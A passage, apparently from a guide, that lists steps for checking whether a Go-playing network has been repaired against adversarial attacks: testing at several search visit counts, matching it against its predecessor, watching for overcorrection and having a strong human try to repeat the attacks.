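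3. **Several visit levels.** Test without search, just above the superhuman threshold and far beyond it, for example at 512, 4,096 and 65,536 visits. Someone who tested the atari-adversary only at 512 visits would have thought the repair useless, and someone who tested it only at 4,096 would have thought it nearly complete.
4. **Ordinary strength.** Play the repaired network against its predecessor with equal search. A match of 1,000 games measures the win rate to within about three percentage points. Also test positions that the old network judged correctly, such as loops that really are safe, in case the repair has overcorrected.
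5. **Human trial.** Have a strong player study the successful attacks and try to repeat them without a computer. Pelrine's published wins include none against the final victim of the nine rounds.
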